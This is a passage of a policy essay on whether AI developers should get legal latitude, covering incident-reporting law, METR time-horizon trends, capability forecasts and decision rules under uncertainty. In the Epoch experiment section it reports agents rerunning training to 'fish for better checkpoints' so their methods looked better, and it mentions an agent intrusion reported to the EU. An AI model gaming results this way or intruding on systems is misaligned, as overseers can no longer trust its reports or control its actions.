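By Levinson and Sachs's test, the industry would be politically entrenched if it could keep its freedom against a majority's wishes. The midterms are some evidence that it can't yet do this. Its political spending raises a separate problem of accountability. The Intercept found that Leading the Future, a group funded largely by an OpenAI executive or investors in the company, had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, which exist so that voters can see who is paying for a campaign.

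### Knowledge that regulators lack

Developers have technical knowledge that regulators need. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that companies can use this advantage to delay binding rules. They quote Anthropic's 2024 response to California's SB 1047, in which the company called the "nascency" of AI evaluation a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early." OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that governments focus on helping such evaluations mature. Yew and Judge think that voluntary tests can make companies the technical authorities on their own safety and steer officials toward self-regulation.

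They don't say that the tests are useless, and Anthropic's point was reasonable, since a law that fixed the testing methods of 2024 would have become outdated. But developers could make the same argument every year. New kinds of models need new tests, so the science of evaluation will always seem immature, and the people best able to judge when it is ready often work for the developers.

Experts who don't work for AI developers may soon do so. Dean Ball, who helped write the federal AI Action Plan, now works for OpenAI. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring. Neither move suggests anything improper, but the government and outside research groups have fewer experts to lose than the developers do.

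### How accountable the developers are

The transparency index is the best available measure of what companies disclose. It scores them out of 100 on subjects including training data, computing, safety tests and the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Part of the fall reflects a change in method. The 2025 edition revised the questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The researchers also had to collect information on six companies themselves. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

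IBM scored 95, so a company can build AI and still score well. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies with that focus tended to score well. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to seek a high one. These scores predate California's SB 53, which may raise later scores, although disclosure is only one part of accountability.

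Outside evaluators can ask harder questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and it gives other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organizations, which publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Evaluation on these terms is much better than relying on a company's own report. But the evaluators can question and judge a company without being able to fine it or stop a release, so their work lacks the consequences that Bovens describes.

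Governments can impose consequences if they learn what happened. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own requirements.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* traces a gap in the European reporting duty to the Act's drafting. Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI products with a particular purpose and never adapted it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Since "property" seems to mean physical objects, a model that broke into another company's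 computers might not trigger the duty.

The European Commission has tried to fix this with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines don't bind courts. It is also unclear how far the duty applies to models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI reported one intrusion by its agents to the EU's AI Office in 2026 but did not report at least one other incident. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the difference.

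California's law, SB 53, has a similar weakness. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. When an incident qualifies, the developer must give the state little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and the state's emergency office has no power under the law to demand an investigation. LawAI recommends that California require reports of stolen weights and autonomous cyberattacks whether or not anyone is hurt. An executive order has already directed state officials to propose a broader definition of a reportable incident, so the gap may not last.

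### Do rules protect incumbents?

Supporters of latitude can make the same argument against rules, which also entrench companies. If complying with a rule cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015 percent of its sales on compliance, at its July rate of revenue. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent, which could decide whether it survives.

California avoids most of this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same expense would be at most 2 percent of revenue. A licensing system would be harder to design fairly, because a newcomer that needed approval before releasing a frontier model might have to pay for lawyers and a safety department before it had earned anything.

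Rules can also create groups with an interest in keeping them. Levinson and Sachs imagine a political coalition that introduces tradable pollution permits partly because the companies that profit from them will resist repeal. Auditors and consultants, as well as established developers, could profit from an AI licensing system and defend it for the same reason.

If rules mainly protected large companies, those companies should want them. Leading the Future's campaign against state rules suggests that its backers expect those rules to hurt them more than having fewer rivals would help. But this is evidence only about the rules they opposed. A developer could reasonably oppose fifty state laws and still support a single federal license that kept competitors out.

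*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) argues that good regulation supports innovation, and uses aviation as an example. The risk of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years, though better engines and navigation also contributed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of regulation. A heavily regulated industry can also be accountable and still be entrenched. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, which gives some support to the view that regulation protects incumbents.

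So far, no AI developer looks impossible to displace. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a prominent index of model performance, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). OpenAI was the world's most valuable private company in 2025, but by July 2026 its annualized revenue was a little over $40 billion, well behind Anthropic's.

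A group of developers can become entrenched even if the leader among them keeps changing. Levinson and Sachs note that the two main American parties compete with each other while supporting ballot rules that keep third parties out, so voters can remove either party but not easily both. Frontier AI developers aren't yet entrenched in this way. According to Mozilla, the top four models on the same index on September 1 were closed, but the next four had weights that were open or promised for release, so outsiders were still close behind.

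Public pressure also grew during 2026, as the backlash against AI election spending shows. This pressure helped produce California's order to strengthen incident reporting and may have encouraged OpenAI to adopt its voluntary disclosure framework. But it depends on public attention, and people can't object to incidents they don't know about.

### Which mechanisms latitude causes

Latitude doesn't cause all of this entrenchment, because several mechanisms would operate under any rule a legislature is likely to pass. The table compares latitude with a disclosure law like California's and lists, for each mechanism, a measure that would address it more directly.

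| Mechanism | Effect of a disclosure law | More direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Little | Limit the release of weights for dangerous models |
| Dependence | Little | Require public services to keep a second supplier |
| Investment | Some, if investors learn early what to expect | Announce future duties before companies commit the money |
| Political influence | Little | Require election groups to reveal their donors |
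| Control of information | Large | Require reports and hire government testers |

The clearest effect of legal latitude is developers' control of information, since they decide what to reveal when no law requires more. Latitude also contributes to the investment problem by letting shareholders and lenders commit money assuming that no rules are coming.

Whether early latitude is responsible for the spread of published weights depends on what rule a government would otherwise have adopted. A ban on releasing dangerous models would have prevented the copies, but a rule requiring only a safety plan would not have. Dependence on AI systems and developers' political influence would grow under most rules, because they come from having a popular product and a lot of money. Drug companies, for example, are among the most regulated in the world and still lobby heavily.

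Replacing latitude with a disclosure law would therefore do little for a critic who worries mainly about dependence or election spending. The law would still raise q by helping officials notice trouble sooner, even if it didn't make a system easier to remove.

Levinson and Sachs observe that politicians can entrench a policy by moving decisions to a friendlier institution. A federal ceiling on state AI laws would entrench legal latitude in this way, by moving decisions from fifty state legislatures to Congress, even if the developers became no richer or harder to replace.

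## Forecasts of AI capability and how far the argument depends on them

Forecasts of AI progress affect the case for latitude mainly through the withdrawal chance (q). If AI improves slowly, a government that sees a clear warning may have years to act before anyone suffers serious harm. If AI improves quickly, the government may have only months, and a new law may come too late.

### How long a warning lasts

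METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete and how long that length takes to double. Suppose the first clear sign of a dangerous ability appears four doublings (a number chosen for illustration) before the ability can do serious harm. At seven months per doubling, the government has 28 months to respond. If each doubling takes half as long, it has 14 months.

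California took about 23 months to put a frontier AI law into effect, from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024 to the start of its successor, SB 53, in January 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce duties on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. That comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because the original proposal had no rules for such models. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU took 44 months.

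Emergency powers work much faster. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 less than eight weeks after the first confirmed American case, and the export-control directive of June 2026 came about two months after Mythos.

| Response | Time taken | With 28 months of warning | With 14 months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control directive, from Mythos | 2 months | 26 months to spare | 12 months to spare |
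| California's SB 53, from the first bill | 23 months | 5 months to spare | 9 months late |
| EU enforcement, from ChatGPT | 44 months | 16 months late | 30 months late |
| EU enforcement, from the first proposal | 63 months | 35 months late | 49 months late |

The government also has to find out about the warning. Let D be the number of doublings between warning and danger, m the months per doubling, d the months before officials learn of the warning, and L the months they then take to put a rule into force. They act in time only if

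D × m ≥ d + L.

The withdrawal chance, q, is the probability that government withdraws latitude before the warning time runs out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, a 20 percent chance of emergency action within three months, a 40 percent chance of a statute after 23 months, and a 40 percent chance of no action for at least five years. With 28 months of warning, q is 60 percent. Halving the doubling time cuts the warning to 14 months, so only emergency action arrives in time and q falls to 20 percent. In the two-period example, latitude needed a q above 40 percent to beat even a permanent rule, so the shorter doubling time reverses the answer.

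A delay in learning of the danger can have the same effect. If officials hear about the warning six months late, they have 22 months to act instead of 28. The statute then comes a month too late, and q is again 20 percent.

D is the weakest number in this calculation because nobody knows how many doublings separate a worrying test result from a disaster, or whether each doubling adds the same amount of danger. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps as degrees of temperature do, so a graph can show a leap or a plateau that mostly reflects what the researchers chose to measure. The calculation can still be useful, but a precise doubling time gives a less precise warning time.

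For cyberattacks, there is another limit that doesn't depend on D. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best model with published weights now scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. A government that wants to keep a new hacking ability from becoming widely available therefore has perhaps half a year to act after a closed model first shows it, and SB 53 took more than three times that long.

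### What METR's time horizons measure

Much of the debate about the speed of AI progress relies on one graph from a 2025 METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper introduced the "50 percent time horizon," the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measured length by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had an estimated horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

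Recent models have improved faster than a seven-month doubling time would imply. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Going from a 50-minute horizon to a month of work, which is roughly 200 times as long, takes about 7.6 doublings. Models would reach a month-long horizon in the summer of 2029 if each doubling took seven months, and around September 2027 if each took four.

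A model that fails half the time is of limited use to a hospital but can still be useful to an attacker, who can often try again. Four independent attempts, each with a 50 percent chance of success, give a 94 percent chance of at least one success. Dangerous uses may therefore become practical before many profitable ones, and a government that judges danger by how widely businesses have adopted AI will tend to recognize it late.

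METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure." One reason is that models now score close to the maximum on some tests, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. By May, Mythos Preview had scored 93.9 percent on SWE-Bench, a widely used set of software problems. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) suggests that the remaining failures might be due as much to errors in the test as to the model.

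METR responded by adding longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

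METR rates the newest models' evaluation design as "borderline above the bar," compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

A second piece of evidence is AI's effect on AI research. If models help their developers build better models, each doubling could take less time just as the government begins to respond.

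METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far to measure AI R&D acceleration from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

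The main estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' are.

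METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but says that other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025. Training models to reason before answering may be one such factor. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures of capability, apparently because developers began using this method. A new method of that kind might raise the rate of progress only once, whereas AI that improves AI research could keep raising it.

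Nobody has shown that the same speed-up applies to METR's time horizons, since the index measures something different. If it does apply, the calculation should start from the recent doubling time of four months rather than the older figure of seven months, because the comparison period began in 2024.

| Assumed pace | Months per doubling | Warning from four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend since 2019 | 7 | 28 months |
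| Recent trend | 4 | 16 months |
| Recent trend, 1.4 times as fast | 2.9 | 11 months |
| Recent trend, 1.9 times as fast | 2.1 | 8 months |

In the last three rows, a legislature that took as long as California's would be 7 to 15 months late. This is a serious problem for the view that lawmakers can wait for clear evidence and then write a good statute.

In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked forecasters what would follow if AI progress became three times as fast. It treated a speed-up of that size as a possible sign that AI was having "truly transformative effects" on research. METR would now not be surprised to find progress at Anthropic running at up to three times the historical rate, though its best guess is well below that.

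The assessment also shows that much of the warning time can pass before the public hears anything. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private version put its central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the public report would have been more informative if it had said "about two."

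METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date of those models. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. If the full warning period is eight months, a four-month delay uses half of it.

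### What AI still can't do in AI research

AI progress can speed up without AI research being fully automated. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed research tasks that staff gave them in daily work. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 percent without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to customers.

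These tasks are more realistic than those in a public test. But OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they will naturally choose harder ones as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. They may also stop handing over work that agents do badly, which would make progress look faster than it is. A doubling in seven months is therefore good evidence that the agents became more useful, but it isn't a measure of the speed of AI progress in general.

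*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 could invent a new method for the later stages of training a model, a task human researchers had recently solved. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. The human solution, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, was too recent for either agent to have seen, and neither had access to the internet.

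Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown, Epoch credited it with 15 percent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and let random variation make their methods look better, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check all of this work, which makes it less useful.

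Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still failed to match it, which suggests that AI has difficulty both having ideas and carrying them out. The experiment covers a single invention, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found something similar in ordinary office work, where none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

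The measurements show rapid progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer and slower progress where someone has to judge it. How much latitude is justified depends partly on which kind of task a danger involves. A computer can check whether an attacker has broken into a network, so the faster trend is the better guide to cyberattacks. The slower trend is more relevant to AI that runs a research program by itself. A government could therefore have years to prepare for that kind of AI but too little time to prepare for cyberattacks.

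### Three forecasts from November 2026

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics.

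Mathematics may be an unusually favorable case. As Newsroom America explains, developers have improved models in mathematics and coding by rewarding correct solutions, a method that is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes years to confirm. Patel's forecast is more convincing the more AI research resembles mathematics. Some AI research does, since a training experiment produces a score within days, but choosing which experiment to run is closer to the tasks on which METR found models weak.

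The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation of human work was 2040.

Erdil and Patel disagree less about policy-relevant risk than these dates suggest. A one-in-five chance of such an explosion within about two years is far too high for a government to ignore, even if the most likely outcome is many years of gradual change. That chance is the part of the forecast that bears most on q, and a legislator who heard only "2040" would miss it.

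In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute that capability is the right thing to forecast. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organizations will determine how soon it changes society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence.

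Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that governments have more time in some areas than in others. A hospital has to retrain staff and change its procedures before AI can transform it, so harms from adoption will usually build slowly. But a criminal who downloads an AI tool needs nobody's permission to use it and has no procedures to change. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks, which makes sense if attackers adopt AI faster than the institutions they attack.

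### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on earlier questions. It checked the first results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters had put the probability of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and AI experts had put it at 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

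Both groups also underestimated progress on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Several surprises in the same direction suggest that the forecasters were too cautious in predicting AI progress. A single surprise would be weak evidence of this, since events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen.

Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), is more worrying for anyone who plans to wait for a warning. In it, experts predicted when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, and most said after 2030. When researchers ran the test, a model already on the market matched such a team. The experts regarded this result as a sign of higher risk, so a government relying on their forecast would have thought the warning was still five years away when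 it had already arrived.

The most famous fast forecast, by contrast, has so far been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the same project, found that progress on the measurable early predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The scenario put superhuman AI programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If progress continues at 65 percent of the predicted speed, they would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028, which would still be very fast.

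The project graded its own work, which is a reason for some caution, although the result didn't flatter it. Others criticized its method. The team relied partly on METR's graph, which it called the best benchmark for predicting very capable AI, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes. One version of its model assumed that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The pseudonymous critic titotal objected in 2025 that such a curve reaches infinity on a nearly fixed date, whatever AI can do today. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the whole infinite series takes

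4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 40 months.

This is a good objection to using the curve to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but it matters much less for estimating how much time a warning gives. Four doublings take about 13.8 months if the doubling time keeps shrinking and 16 months if it stays at four months. Forecasters can therefore disagree by decades about when AI will surpass everyone and still agree within a few months about how long a government has after a particular warning.

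The Forecasting Research Institute found no strong relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk from AI. A government therefore can't settle the argument by asking the most accurate forecasters of 2025 whether AI will be catastrophic. The forecasting record supports planning for progress that is faster or slower than forecast, and it gives no reason to treat forecasts of slow progress as the safe ones.

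### Slow, steady and sudden progress

Latitude is easiest to justify if progress is slow. At seven months per doubling, the government can see a danger, debate a law and still have a few months left, as long as it learns of the danger promptly. But slow progress also gives AI companies more time to gain customers and political influence before a warning arrives, so a government with 28 months to act may by then find it harder to pass a law. The 40 percent chance of a timely statute in the earlier illustration might no longer apply.

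If progress continues at the recent pace of four months per doubling, a legislature that starts from nothing will probably be too late. One that has already drafted a bill, hired specialists and settled the main disputes could act in time. The case for latitude then depends on whether anyone is doing that work while the law waits. Most supporters describe the waiting period as a time for gathering evidence and say less about preparing to act on it.

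If a sudden leap took an AI ability from harmless to dangerous within a month or two, only emergency powers and rules already in force could help. Latitude would also have produced little useful information, because the warning would arrive together with the harm. Supporters of latitude can fairly reply that a rule written before the leap may target the wrong thing, as a threshold based on training computation would if the leap came from letting models think for longer. This objection is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a duty to tell the government what a new model can do.

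For each pace, the table uses the invented response chances from the start of this discussion (20 percent for emergency action within three months and 40 percent for a statute after 23 months). It assumes that officials learn of the warning at once.

| Pace | Warning time | Withdrawal chance (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28 months | 60% |
| Steady | 16 months | 20% |
| Sudden | 2 months | Close to 0% |

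Someone who gives these paces probabilities of 30, 50 and 20 percent should expect an average q of 28 percent, which is too low for latitude to beat even a permanent rule in the two-period example. Raising the average to 40 percent would take a probability of at least 56 percent for slow progress, with the other two probabilities kept in the same ratio. Given these response chances, the case for latitude therefore holds only if slow progress is more likely than not.

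Supporters can instead dispute the estimates of q, the chance of a timely government response, because a sudden danger looks like an emergency and governments act fastest in emergencies. If there were a 60 percent chance that emergency action would arrive within two months, q would be at least 60 percent at every pace, and latitude would be better than a permanent rule on any of the forecasts. The disagreement would then be about how much to trust emergency powers. So far, governments have used these powers against AI mainly in one directive, which sorted users by citizenship.

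### Why Ball expects superintelligence and opposes most rules

People who forecast rapid AI progress don't always support regulation. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dean Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent, and said that AI was on course to get there in five to ten years or a little longer. Many advocates of strict rules hold similar views about timing, but Ball thought most proposals for governing AI were premature, including those meant for exactly this situation.

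He gave several reasons. He doubts that intelligence alone can solve every problem, because a system needs access to the physical world, and people replace physical equipment slowly. For example, some American nuclear submarines are not due to retire until the 2050s. He also thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity, since an AI that wanted power would do better by creating economic value than by using force. Finally, he thinks people don't yet understand the long-term problem well enough to write rules for it.

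The point about slow equipment is persuasive for an AI takeover that needs factories or weapons, but much less so for harms that happen entirely in software, which can spread in hours. The claim about incentives is harder to assess. Companies sometimes gain power by creating value, but a company that creates a great deal of value can also become very hard to restrain, so even Ball's benign scenario could end with a low q.

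Ball worries that AI could upset the balance between workers and owners that has let economic growth benefit most people. He compares this to the agricultural revolution, which by some accounts left ordinary people less healthy than hunter-gatherers. He also rejects the idea that punishing terrorists after a pandemic would be enough, and thinks AI companies have some responsibility to prevent well-known kinds of misuse. But he objects to early rules because they could lock in the wrong arrangement. Someone who shares his fears but thinks companies will lock in the wrong arrangement could favor early rules.

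Ball goes further in his later writing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he asks readers to assume that AI companies may soon automate much of their research, partly because so much of it is software engineering. He says he will argue that this would change the field enough to "merit targeted policy action," whatever it leads to. This position is narrower than general support for regulation, but it makes a particular capability the reason to act, without waiting to see whether it does harm.

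Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. In September he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Pachocki and Ball agree that AI is speeding up its own development. They disagree about how likely the resulting systems are to escape control and how much damage a badly designed rule would do, and a better forecast of capability would settle neither question.

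### What doesn't depend on the forecast

Learning about a danger earlier helps whether AI progress is fast or slow. Suppose a reporting duty cuts the delay before officials hear of a warning from four months to one. The three months saved are about a tenth of a 28-month warning period and more than a third of an eight-month one. The duty is therefore worth more to someone who expects fast progress, but someone who expects slow progress has no reason to oppose it unless reporting is expensive.

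The same is true of preparation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But a government doesn't have to accept that forecast to see the value of hiring people who can test a model or draft a rule. If AI progresses slowly, the government will have paid some salaries earlier than it needed to.

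A federal limit on state AI rules makes a timely response less likely under every forecast, unless Congress replaces those rules with federal duties. California took 23 months to act, and Congress has already gone longer without acting. The hope of withdrawing developers' legal latitude in time therefore can't justify blocking state laws, so the justification has to be the damage those laws would do.

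Slow progress also can't justify latitude when the alternative is a rule that is easy to repeal. In the two-period example, an even chance of repealing an unnecessary rule raised the q required to justify latitude to 80 percent. With the response chances used here, q would be only 60 percent even if a 28-month warning were certain. Forecasts matter most when the rule would be hard to repeal and there is real doubt about whether AI is harmful.

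Fast progress doesn't favor every rule, because it also makes delays set developers back further. A two-month delay would set them back by less than a third of a doubling at the old pace, half a doubling at the recent pace, and almost a whole doubling if progress is now 1.9 times the recent pace. Supporters of latitude who fear losing a race with China should therefore worry more about slow licensing if they expect faster progress. A duty to report what a model can do causes no comparable delay.

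## How to decide when the probabilities are disputed

Better forecasts of AI capability would not settle how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The two-period example assumed a 20 percent chance that AI is harmful. If nobody can defend a figure like that, a government has to choose without one or work out which choices don't depend on it.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation but treats AI as a possible case. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that people can't yet imagine some of the events that matter. Decision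 theorists have several rules for such cases, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of approach as unsolved.

### Expected value

Suppose a government can either leave developers free or impose a modest duty on them to let outsiders test their most capable models and to report serious incidents. In this invented example, the duty costs society $6 billion more than it saves by preventing everyday fraud and hacking. If there is no chance of a catastrophe, leaving developers free is better by $6 billion.

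Now suppose AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe that does L in damage, and the duty would prevent one such catastrophe in ten. The expected-value rule multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It favors the duty if

0.1 × p × L > $6 billion.

The table compares human extinction with a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The figure for extinction is $80,000 trillion, which is 8 billion lives at $10 million each, roughly the value US regulators put on preventing one death. It leaves out future generations.

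| Chance of catastrophe | Better choice if the loss is $10 trillion | Better choice if the loss is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Latitude, by $6 billion | Latitude, by $5.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | Latitude, by $6 billion | Duty, by $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | Latitude, by $5 billion | Duty, by $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | Duty, by $4 billion | Duty, by $80 trillion |

The duty breaks even if the $10 trillion catastrophe has a probability of 0.6 percent. Officials may not need to agree on an exact probability to use that threshold. If they agree only that the chance is between 1 and 5 percent, they should adopt the duty, because it pays for itself anywhere in that range. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. It can't settle the question if the agreed range is 0.1 to 5 percent, because the duty would not pay for itself at the low end.

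For extinction, the duty breaks even at a probability of about one in 1.3 million. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance is one in a million but not if it is one in ten million, and nobody can tell those chances apart for something that has never happened. The same arithmetic supports much more drastic measures. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion and removed the danger completely would be worthwhile at any probability above one in 80,000.

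The assumption that the duty prevents one catastrophe in ten is just as hard to check. Policy should depend on how much a rule changes the chance of disaster, and someone who estimated the chance of extinction perfectly could still be badly wrong about the rule's effect on it.

### Maximin and regret

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it doesn't require probabilities. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which one option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly the better choice.

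Maximin does not favor the modest duty over latitude, although people usually assume that it favors safety rules. The table gives the losses in billions of dollars.

| What happens | Loss under latitude | Loss under the duty |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0 | 6 |
| A catastrophe that the duty would prevent | 10,000 | 6 |
| A catastrophe that the duty would not prevent | 10,000 | 10,006 |

The worst outcome under the duty is a catastrophe plus the duty's $6 billion cost, so latitude is narrowly better under maximin. The duty makes a catastrophe less likely, but maximin doesn't take likelihood into account. A policy would be better than latitude under maximin if it made the catastrophe impossible or limited the damage, for instance if early reports let officials contain an attack.

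A related rule, minimax regret, is closer to the idea of "better safe than sorry". Regret is the difference between the result you got and the best result you could have had in the same circumstances. A government's regret could reach $9,994 billion if it chose latitude (second row), but at most $6 billion if it chose the duty. Under minimax regret, the government picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the duty.

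*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) extends both expected value and minimax regret to surprises that nobody has listed. Suppose officials can list only ordinary outcomes, in which the duty loses $6 billion, and they give unlisted surprises 1 percent of the weight. The paper's version of expected value favors the duty only if it would do at least about $600 billion better than latitude in every surprise. Its version of minimax regret favors the duty if latitude could do that much worse in at least one surprise. The choice of rule can therefore determine whether the same ignorance justifies the duty.

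### Four precautionary principles

The weak precautionary principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious harm. Governments endorsed a version of it for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The principle answers the objection that nobody has proved AI dangerous, but someone still has to decide whether a particular protection is cost-effective.

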